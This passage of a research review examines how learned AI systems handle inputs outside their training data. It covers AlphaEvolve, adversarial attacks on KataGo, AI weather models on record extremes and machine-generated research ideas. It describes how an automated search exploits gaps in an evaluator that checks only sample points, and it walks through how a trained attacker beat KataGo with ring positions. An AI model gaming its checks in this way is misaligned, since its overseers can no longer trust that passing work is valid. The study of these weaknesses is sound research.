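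Later work has extended the method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions new results from AlphaEvolve on how hard it is even to approximate the best answer to some route-planning problems. According to Hassabis, Google DeepMind was testing AlphaEvolve by 2026 on problems from data centres to quantum computing. By then, researchers had also adapted it to speed up calculations on encrypted data. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open version of the approach that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

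Building a good evaluator can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A search will exploit any gap between what the evaluator measures and what its user wants. For example, if a curve must stay above zero everywhere but the evaluator checks only 1,000 points, a curve that dips below zero between those points gets full marks.

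The number of trials matters as much as the quality of the check. One computer can run a million one-second tests in less than 12 days, while a million week-long laboratory tests, run one after another, would take about 19,000 years.

### A weak player that beats superhuman programs

Self-play also has a training distribution, namely the positions that come up when the program plays itself. Idealised versions of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, so any real training run covers almost none of them.

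Wang and colleagues looked for exploitable gaps by training an attacker solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first attacker beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to end the game too early. They blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained another attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture.

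Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at that setting, and 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, so it did not beat KataGo by playing Go well.

People can use the trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it from the attacker's games and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. He also beat a KataGo bot that started with nine extra stones, though a human professional given that lead would almost never lose.

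The failure supports the moderate version of the claim, that learned systems cannot handle new combinations. The rules and the board were the same as in training, and only the arrangement of stones was unusual. But the episode also shows that search can discover new strategies. Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. A learned attacker found it using about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

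### How well defences have held

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games from ring positions. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training against the improved network, it won again with a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on newer networks and tried two others. One trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer. The table gives the results of new attackers trained against each defended program.

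| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78 |

The defences did help. One new attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81 percent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. Defending against a known attack also took little compute compared with finding a new one. But the programs did not learn the general idea. Most of the reliable new attacks again used rings, with different sizes or different stones inside them. A person finds all of these about equally easy to defend against, while the trained programs treated them as separate problems. Because the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play itself, in which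 a program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots.

Unfamiliar positions do not always cause such failures. Leela Chess Zero, another self-play program, coped fairly well with the randomly placed pieces in Pleiss and colleagues' chess test. But doing well on average in random positions gives a program little protection against an opponent who chooses which unfamiliar positions it faces.

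### When the rules change

The legal scholar Frank Fagan makes a stronger objection in *The Un-Modeled World* (2022). He imagines that the Go champion Ke Jie changes the rules so that players can capture stones only at the edges of the board. Fagan asserts that Ke would then easily defeat AlphaGo until the program was retrained.

Fagan reports no test of this prediction, but it is plausible. A champion would see at once that stones in the centre had become impossible to capture, while AlphaGo's networks would still evaluate positions by the old rules. Programmers could add the new rule to the search so that it simulated captures correctly, but its estimates of who was winning would still come from networks trained on the old game.

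In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues discuss a transformer that plays standard chess at grandmaster level but drops close to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. The model plays without search and did not learn by self-play, so its failure is weak evidence about AlphaZero.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) comes closer to a change of rules. It tested self-play agents in poker and other small games while an adversary removed some of their actions. The agents did much worse, and further training did not restore their performance. In one family of simplified poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2-fold in a game with 50 states to 4.8-fold in one with 5,531. But losing good options would hurt even a perfect player, so not all of the damage shows a failure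 to adapt.

The words "until the algorithm has had a chance to retrain" greatly limit the objection. A self-play program needs no human games to learn a new version of Go, only the new rules and enough computing time. Schut and colleagues mention that AlphaZero has learned variants of chess as well as the standard game. A person would still adapt far sooner, so the objection shows a real difference in speed, but it doesn't show that machines can never learn the changed game.

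Fagan's main concern is law, where the objection is stronger. People change their behaviour in response to a new rule, often in ways that nobody has written down, and no simulator can replay their choices a million times. Fagan cites prisoners released in Wisconsin in 2011, of whom 2,379 reoffended within three years. Each new set of results for a program to learn from takes three years to collect, and by then the behaviour it is meant to predict may have changed.

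## Learned weather models and record-breaking events

Weather is one of the cleanest real-world tests of whether a learned system can handle values outside the range it was trained on. It follows known physical laws, it keeps producing heat, wind and rain beyond anything on record, and forecasters find out within days whether a prediction was right. Learned models can also be compared with physics-based models, which calculate the motion of the air from equations and so do not need past extremes to learn from.

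### A regression from today's weather to tomorrow's

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write a learned weather model as

x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t))

where x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, NN is a neural network and Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. In FourCastNet, an early model of this kind, x holds 20 quantities at about a million grid points. To reach day ten, the model takes each forecast as the input for the next step. The training data cover about 40 years and usually come from ERA5, a reanalysis, which combines old observations with a physics-based model to estimate past weather over the whole globe.

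By one older estimate, forecasting from data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records. Learned models trained on 40 years of records beat the best physics-based models on many standard scores, so they must use data far more efficiently than that estimate assumed.

Learned weather models do not reproduce the physics in full. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained such a network to run backwards and predict earlier weather, and it stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. A physics simulation run backwards fails almost at once, because small errors grow explosively instead of being damped by friction and mixing. The researchers trace the networks' ability to their coarse training data, which leave out small, fast motions. A model can therefore forecast ordinary weather very well without having learned the physics that would govern a stronger storm.

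### Training without the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether the weather model FourCastNet could forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record. To create one artificially, the researchers deleted every training sample in which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this cut removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 storms, along with a quarter of the data. They trained FourCastNet on the remaining data and, for comparison, on the full data and on a set of the same reduced size that kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random weights.

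The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa. Both comparison versions forecast the storms' strengthening fairly well, though somewhat too weakly. The version trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. Its forecasts went about 8 hPa below the limit of its training data, while the real storms went at least 18 hPa below it. When the forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in training, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

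Standard scores did not reveal this, because the three versions were about equally good at predicting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. A forecaster using the deprived model would have seen a confident prediction of a moderate storm.

The training data still contained pressures below 988 hPa, in winter storms at higher latitudes. These examples did not help the model predict tropical cyclones with pressures that low, probably because the two kinds of storm work differently. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from condensing moisture and has its strongest winds close to the centre, whereas a winter storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air.

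Sun and colleagues then removed strong cyclones in just one ocean from the training data. A model trained without any from the Western Pacific still forecast that Category 5 storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa, and the same held for the North Atlantic. In the Western Pacific, it matched the fully trained model on 3 of 13 storms and did worse on the rest. This counts as generalisation because the model could have inferred the location from its inputs and learned a separate rule for each ocean.

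The experiment tested one model on one type of event. The researchers chose FourCastNet partly because it takes relatively little computing power to train, but each of their 25 runs still took a week on four processors. They expect newer models to share the weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but they did not test any.

### Dubai's rain and storms from elsewhere

In April 2024, Dubai had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide. The most rain in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, nevertheless forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm.

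In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a model could forecast the Dubai storm. It might extrapolate from weaker rain around Dubai, or apply what it learned from equally heavy rain in similar storms elsewhere, which they call translocation. Dubai's storm was a regional gray swan, meaning that it was unprecedented there but not in the world. A global gray swan would exceed every similar event anywhere in the training data.

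The northward wind and the humidity were each within Dubai's past range, but together they carried more moisture north than had ever been recorded in the area. In this report's terms, the storm was a new value for Dubai and a new combination of place and storm type for the model.

To find out which method GraphCast had used, the researchers trained it further on altered data. They capped rainfall in similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm per 12 hours and left Dubai's data unchanged. Its rainfall forecast for the 2024 storm fell to just over 30 mm, but the model still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure, and its global accuracy barely changed.

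This shows that rain in distant places affects the forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate. The capped records contained powerful, moisture-laden storms that supposedly dropped only 30 mm, and even a model capable of extrapolation would have learned that false rule. Deleting the cyclones was a better test because it removed records without falsifying the rest.

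A forecast can be too low for an extreme event for several reasons, only some of which involve novelty. GraphCast also underpredicted heavy rain that was within the range of its training data. For five storms with about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, it predicted peaks of 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this to smoothing. Networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, and a sharp peak in slightly the wrong place is penalized more in training than a blurred one. FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose to 44 mm at a lead time of one day, so an inability to exceed the local record does not fully explain its earlier failure.

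Whether translocation counts as extrapolation depends on how we describe the data, as it did for the points around a circle. If we consider only Dubai's rainfall, 60 mm is far outside the range of known examples. But if the network represents similar storms in similar ways wherever they occur, the same event may lie between known examples. Sun and colleagues suggest this but have not examined the network's internal values to check.

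### Errors on record heat, cold and wind

A single storm may not be representative, so *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the 1979–2017 record for its grid cell and calendar month. In 2020 alone there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them in neighbouring cells during the same event. The paper compared GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

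The learned models were generally more accurate than HRES when tested on all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at nearly every forecast length, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The learned models' forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. A model that could never forecast above the old record would show this pattern for heat, because when the temperature exceeded the record by m degrees, its forecast would be at least m degrees too low. Errors in HRES grew much less with the margin, and for cold records they hardly grew at all.

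Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. But the apparent ceiling on their forecasts is local, and most local heat records are ordinary temperatures elsewhere on Earth. If GraphCast could apply what it learned about heavy rain in other places to Dubai, it is unclear why it could not do the same with heat.

### How the choice of score changes the ranking

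Scoring forecasts only on days when a record fell leaves out false alarms. A model that forecast a record every day would never miss one, and its false alarms would not count. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how this selection affects the evaluation of forecasts for 2022. Zhongwei Zhang, who led the study of records, also worked on this paper. The table gives their results for heat records.

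| Model | Records missed (%) | Record forecasts that were false alarms (%) | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 46.9 | 65.1 | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 69.9 | 49.8 | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73.2 | 29.4 | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 81.6 | 49.8 | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest records but raised the most false alarms. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the days with records, HRES again did best. On a score that also counts false alarms, all three learned models did better than HRES when forecasting further ahead. Neither score is neutral, since the first ignores false alarms on other days and the second can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. After they corrected each model's tendency to forecast too many or too few extremes, the forecasts were about equally informative.

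This tendency arises partly because a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one of them. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to reach 36 or 40 degrees and the record is 39. The trained model would forecast 38 and never predict a new record, whereas a simulation that gives 36 or 40 with equal probability would predict a record half the time.

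This explains why learned models forecast too few records, but not why their errors on record days are larger than those of HRES. On days that reach 40 degrees, the average forecast is always 2 degrees too low, while the simulation is exactly right half the time and 4 degrees too low otherwise. Both are 2 degrees too low on average, but the simulation has the larger root-mean-square error (2.8 degrees against 2). HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. Its excess of record forecasts would help for heat, and the data used to judge it also come from its own forecasting system. But HRES did not forecast too many cold or wind records, so it is still plausible that part of the explanation is a real weakness of the learned models beyond their usual range.

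Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the selection problem by also looking at cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, broke the record, and HRES still outperformed the learned models.

### Models that forecast a range of outcomes

Newer learned models produce many possible outcomes instead of one average, so researchers can compare them fairly with a physics-based ensemble, a set of simulations from slightly different starting points. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for land temperatures in 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than all 50 simulations in the European Centre's ensemble. The figure was 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2, a learned model from Google DeepMind, and 11 to 21 percent for WeatherGen, another learned model.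 Both learned models also gave better probabilities for records than the European Centre's ensemble, by a score that penalizes false alarms as well as misses.

A simple statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble cut its miss rate to 9–16 percent, which means many of the misses came from a bias that forecasters can remove. But the corrected ensemble forecast too many records, and the learned models still had better overall scores.

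The result depends somewhat on which data the forecasts are judged against. ERA5 and the European Centre's operational analysis each contain more than 600,000 local heat records for 2022, but they share only 317,268. The two learned models lost most of their lead, and sometimes fell behind, when judged against ERA5. They led again, though by less, when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. They missed 50 to 52 percent of station records, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physics-based ensemble.

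Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out a limit on extrapolation, but show that any such limit does not currently make these models worse than the physics-based ensemble at forecasting record heat. For someone who has to issue a heat warning, how the models compare matters more than whether such a limit exists.

Results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three probabilistic models on 178 cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. FGN, the design behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. It also located the areas of strongest wind more accurately. But FGN and GenCast, the design behind WeatherGen, underestimated peak winds, and the European Centre's ensemble was more accurate.

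These models' training data included strong cyclones, so the test concerns rare events more than unprecedented ones. The weak winds may also come from the data, because ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* supports this explanation. It describes a model that was trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as the usual atmospheric data, and that forecast intensity better than a specialised physics-based model with a much finer grid.

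A storm's path can also be unlike most of those in the training data. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but worse for the rare storms that turn abruptly.

### A generator that had not seen the worst storms

The best evidence that a learned model can go beyond the storms it was trained on comes from StormGen, which generates rainfall sequences for planning flood defences. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, built it from ten years of hourly rainfall data for southeast Texas. They withheld from training the 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey.

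StormGen then generated 32 continuations of each withheld storm from its opening rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm. For a typical storm, 34.4 percent of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak. This share did not fall steadily as the storms became more severe. Given a single hour of rain from about the time Harvey made landfall, StormGen generated 64 continuations that lasted between 32 and 96 hours. The recorded storm lasted 71 hours.

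StormGen and FourCastNet had different tasks, so their seemingly opposite results are not directly comparable. StormGen was instructed to generate an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict one from the state of the atmosphere. StormGen's training data also excluded combinations of peak and duration, so a withheld storm's peak could still appear in a shorter training storm, or its duration in a milder one. StormGen shows that a learned model can produce plausible storms outside the range of its training examples. It does not show how likely those storms are, and Tsao and colleagues advise planners to treat them as scenarios, not as extra years of record.

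### Simulated extremes and hybrid models

Giving more weight to rare events in training cannot help with events that are missing from the training data. One proposed remedy is to simulate such events with a physics-based model and add them to the data. But this takes a lot of computation, because the model has to run for a very long time before it produces a once-in-10,000-years heat wave.

*AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed to study rare events by stopping unpromising simulations and copying promising ones. Suppose a heat wave requires three developments in a row, each with a 1 in 10 chance. Of 400 ordinary simulations, most likely none would produce the heat wave. If the program instead replaces each of the roughly 40 simulations that pass the first stage with ten copies, and does the same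 after the second stage, about 40 will produce it. Multiplying the shares that pass each stage gives the correct probability of 1 in 1,000. Because it is hard to tell early which simulations are promising, Lancelin and colleagues use a learned weather model to choose them, while a physics-based model simulates the weather itself.

In a simplified climate model, 400 simulations chosen this way gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years. The same number of ordinary simulations gave reliable frequencies only for heat waves up to about as rare as once in 50 years. The learned model, trained on 100 simulated years, was good enough to rank the simulations, but by itself it got the frequencies wrong even for events expected every decade or so.

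In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that solves the equations of motion on a coarse grid and adds learned corrections for what the grid leaves out. They repeatedly adjusted the starting weather for Hurricane Fiona, which hit Canada in 2022, until the simulated storm hit the east coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The storm's pressure fell to 919 hPa, lower than Sandy's 940 hPa. None of 1,000 random adjustments of similar size came close to producing such a storm. However, the grid was too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, and the method doesn't estimate how likely the storm is.

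Both methods can supply extreme examples, and it is reasonable to expect that training on them would improve forecasts, but neither group tested this by retraining a forecasting model. The case for simply adding physical rules to a learned model is weaker. In the cyclone experiment, FourCastNet violated the normal balance between wind and pressure near the storm's centre about as badly when its training data included strong storms as when it didn't. Breaking that rule was therefore probably not the main reason it failed.

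### Systems that reason or search

These weather models compute each forecast in a fixed sequence of steps and cannot check it before the weather arrives. A system that searches for a proof or a program can discard wrong attempts, because its verifier works as well on unfamiliar problems as on familiar ones. The weather models' ceiling on record temperatures is therefore weak evidence about how well such systems handle new problems.

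This evidence is more relevant to the learned judgement that guides a search. FourCastNet predicted weakening storms with no indication of uncertainty, much as KataGo rated its position as nearly won shortly before losing its stones. In Lancelin and colleagues' method, a biased judgement of this kind did limited damage because a physics-based simulation produced every heat wave they counted. A reasoning system could likewise run a physics-based model instead of forecasting a record from memory, but its answer would be only as good as that model. The physics-based model HRES missed nearly half of the heat records in 2022.

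## Machine-generated ideas and data in the empirical sciences

Researchers may need months to find out whether a project idea is good, and no program can grade it sooner. Most studies of machine-generated research ideas have therefore relied on expert opinion.

### Blind ratings of research ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle language) to write one project proposal each within ten days. All the proposals were for new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or factual errors. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Another program rewrote both sets of proposals in the same style, and 79 reviewers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a person or the system had written them.

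The model's ideas averaged higher than the researchers' for novelty (5.64 versus 4.84), a statistically significant difference. They averaged slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 versus 6.61), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The comparison favoured the model in one respect, because a ranking program picked its best ideas from 4,000 rough ones per topic. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43 percent of ideas they had worked on. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can offer when its ideas are heavily filtered than of whether it is more inventive than an expert at their best.

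Sifting was also limited because only about 200 of each 4,000 ideas were distinct. The rest were too similar to earlier ones, although the model was given the titles of previous ideas and told to avoid repeating them. The number of distinct ideas had levelled off by the end, so generating more would have added few new ones.

The reviewers did not agree much either. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves and checked how often the halves agreed on which ideas were best and worst. They agreed 56.1 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9 percent for papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference, whose reviewers could see results.

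### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea from the first study. The model had generated 24 of these ideas, and people had written the other 19. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea, and could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each then wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

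| Score (1–10) | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The model's ideas dropped significantly more than people's on all four scores. They ended up scoring lower than people's, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The difference is significant on every score except novelty if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation. But reviews of the same paper are not independent, so it is safer to conclude only that the model's lead disappeared.

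Reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed that the method would work, but those who read the finished papers could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative or used too much computing power. The model was also worse at judging what could be done in three months. Six of its proposals called for human raters, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money, but leaving out those six did not change the result.

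The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because running an experiment cannot make an idea less new. The first reviewers were probably responding in part to how new the proposals sounded, and a complete paper made it easier to see how close the method was to existing work. Stricter reviewers do not explain the fall, since the novelty scores for people's ideas did not drop.

### Ideas from newer models

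Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. Studies of newer models have judged many more ideas, but without testing them.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they found four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it and asked each of nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to propose a new idea based on those works' titles and abstracts. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then classified every idea, human or machine, by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of method it used.

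Between 47 and 64 percent of the models' ideas set out to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12 percent of the ideas in the published papers. To measure the overall difference, Chen and colleagues used

½ Σ |p − q|

where p and q are the shares of human and machine ideas in each category. This gives the share of a model's ideas that would have to move to another category to match the human pattern. For the type of gap, it was 35 percent for the closest model and 52 percent for the furthest.

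Extended reasoning made each model's ideas less varied. It raised the share of connecting ideas from 50 to 71 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 52 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two models tested with it. When these two models read the same earlier papers, their ideas were also more similar to each other than to the human idea.

The task may have encouraged this preference, because the prompt instructed models to look for gaps across several papers. But Chen and colleagues saw the same preference with other wordings. The human ideas also came from finished papers, shaped by months of work and peer review, while each model answered once.

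Connecting two literatures is a new combination, and it can be valuable, as Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome was. The models' weakness in this study was relying on this approach far more than people did. Replacing one part of a method with something better was the main step in 9 percent of human ideas, but in under 1 percent of those from the two models examined in detail. Most of those replacements are also new combinations, so the study provides little evidence about new concepts.

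*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals from six models, four of them released in 2026, with real papers from 2026. Human reviewers rated the proposals lower than the papers on most measures. A finished paper is a harder standard than a colleague's proposal, but the newest models may have seen some of these papers in training, which would help them.

Automatic judges are not yet a good substitute for people, though they would make such studies far cheaper. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons in which active researchers chose between two machine-generated ideas. The choices of the 14 models tested as judges often differed from the researchers' choices, especially on feasibility.

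### What a rating of novelty measures

When reviewers call an idea novel, they mean that they know of nothing like it. That judgment depends on what they have read, and they can miss the resemblance when an old method has a new name. In the 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to show that an idea was not new. Other reviewers may have been unaware of similar papers.

Many research ideas are missing from the literature because experts saw at once that they would fail, so an idea can also be new because it is bad. Boden's definition of creativity requires value as well as novelty, and an untested proposal gives little evidence of value.

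*HindSight* (2026) tries to avoid relying on opinion by checking whether machine-generated ideas match later papers. Among 200 ideas, those that a language model rated as more novel were less likely to have a match (the rank correlation was −0.29). The paper concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be right, but a truly novel idea is also less likely to occur to anyone else within a few years. A score based on later papers measures how well a model predicts where a field is going, which is useful but almost the opposite of originality.

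### Asking a model to produce measurements

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, make a stronger claim about the limits of language models. They say that a task is beyond a model's reach if it meets any one of three conditions:

- It requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data.
- It depends on causal relationships that the model did not learn from its training data.
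- It concerns information that appeared only after the training data ended.

Their test case was a short circuit in a small circuit with three diodes, which limit the voltage. They had real measurements from earlier work. They asked GPT-5.2 to write a program that generates ten minutes of data for the same experiment, first giving it only the nominal voltages and currents, and then the full experimental procedure. The table shows the average values at the 2.5-volt setting.

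| Source of the data | Voltage (V) | Current (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Real measurements | 0.91 | 8.5 |
| Model without the procedure | 2.50 | 50.0 |
| Model with the procedure | 0.05 | 4.9 |

Without the procedure, the generated power was about 16 times too high. The noise was also wrong. Successive real voltage readings were similar because a sensor responds gradually, but the generated readings were almost independent of each other. With the procedure, the data contained extreme outliers, and current tended to fall as voltage rose, which makes no sense for a simple resistance. Asking the model to write out the numbers without a program produced even stranger distributions.

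Kimuya and colleagues give most weight to a different result. In the generated data, resistance equalled voltage divided by current to within 10⁻¹⁶ ohms, while the real data showed discrepancies of about 0.006 ohms. They call such precision physically impossible and take it as proof that the model did not treat voltage and current as separate measurements. But the prompt asked for a "computed" resistance, and the program calculated it by dividing voltage by current, so the values would agree this closely however noisy the measurements were. In the real data, power equals voltage times current just as exactly, and there they treat the agreement as a sign of consistency.

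Another of their tests fits each data set to the equation

v = iR + nV_T ln(i/I_s)

where v is voltage, i is current, R is the resistance of the short circuit, and the last term describes a diode. The generated data fit it badly. But for the real data R² was also slightly negative, which means that the equation predicted the voltage less well than simply guessing the average every time. The study also covers only one circuit and one model, and dates that model to March 2024, before any version of GPT-5 existed.

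The three conditions do not explain the failures well either. Kimuya and colleagues argue that the experiment lies outside the hull without calculating the hull, and image classifiers are accurate on pictures that lie outside theirs. The third condition applies to people as much as to models, since nobody can report a measurement that has not been made and does not follow from what is known.

Much of the failure comes from missing facts rather than a lack of creativity. The current in a short circuit depends on the resistance of the wire and its contacts, which the first prompt did not give. The model's second program assumed a resistance between 0.001 and 0.02 ohms, and the current at a given voltage varies by a factor of 20 across that range. An engineer without a laboratory could have arrived at 8.5 amperes only by luck.

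An engineer who had read the procedure would probably still have done better in some ways, such as by inferring a voltage of roughly 0.7 to 1 volt from the diodes and spotting the outliers on a graph. Failures to do so are modelling errors, but the researchers did not give the same two prompts to engineers, so we don't know how much of the gap these errors explain.

### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists can test models on questions whose answers follow from known principles, so missing measurements aren't a problem. Dan Kagan-Kans interviewed seven of them for Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026). One was Suvrat Raju, of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, who had asked colleagues for results they had worked out but never published. The 50 resulting problems each take a leading physicist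 about a day to solve.

In September, leading models solved about 60 percent of the problems in preliminary tests. GPT-6 Astra later matched the official answers on nearly 90 percent. Raju and a colleague then showed it the human solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong. It replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions, and it was nearly always right. Its corrected score was 49 out of 50, and each correct answer cost less than $3 on average.

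This is strong evidence that a model can work out results that weren't in its training data. The problems require new combinations of known methods, and Raju describes them as close to the hardest well-defined calculations that people can do. The same article reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took ten hours to reproduce the core of a doctoral thesis that had taken a year and 500 pages of calculation. This is weaker evidence because the thesis may have been in the model's training data.

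Calculation is only part of the work, and its share varies between fields. Daniel Harlow of MIT told Kagan-Kans that most of the effort in his area goes into deciding what to do, and that he is about 95 percent done by the time he has something to calculate. He uses language models mainly to learn about other parts of physics. At an event covered by Physics World, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, said that models can only give "the consensus response" to hard questions, while good physicists depart from the consensus.

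GPT-6 Astra's corrections count against that claim as a general one, because the model rejected the experts' answers and was right. But we can't test whether a question is worth asking in the way we can demonstrate an error in a calculation, line by line. Ginsberg's view is more plausible for choosing questions, and the similarity that Chen and colleagues found between different models' ideas supports it to some extent.

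Models can already take part in research beyond set problems. The physics blog 4gravitons describes a project in which about $1,000 of AI work produced a significant next step in an existing research programme. The blog adds that this is little evidence on whether AI can make a field-defining breakthrough. An opinion piece in Defector mentions an AI attempt that used 400 million tokens and failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Physicists have also failed at this for decades, so the failure is weak evidence of a difference between models and physicists.

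If two theories agree with every existing measurement, more calculation cannot show which is true. Someone has to find a case where their predictions differ and then run the experiment.

### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

Some machine-generated hypotheses have passed such a test. In 2025 Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, proposed that ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma, might treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. This was a new combination of a known drug and a known disease. When people tested the drug on cells from the back of the eye, the cells became better at clearing away debris, as Robin had predicted. A result in cells does not show that the drug helps patients.

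Si and colleagues point out that projects of this kind had tested only one or two ideas each, too few to show how often such ideas succeed. Even if both of two tested ideas work, the true success rate could be as low as 22 percent (at 95 percent confidence). Researchers are also more likely to publish successes than failures, and they usually test the most promising proposals. A confirmed hypothesis therefore shows that a model can produce a good idea, but the 43 randomly assigned projects are better evidence of how good its typical ideas are, at least for a model from 2024.

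## Open problems in mathematics solved with AI

An open problem in mathematics is a precise question that nobody has answered, so a model cannot have memorized the answer. Anyone with the right mathematical background can check a proposed proof line by line, without months of laboratory work.

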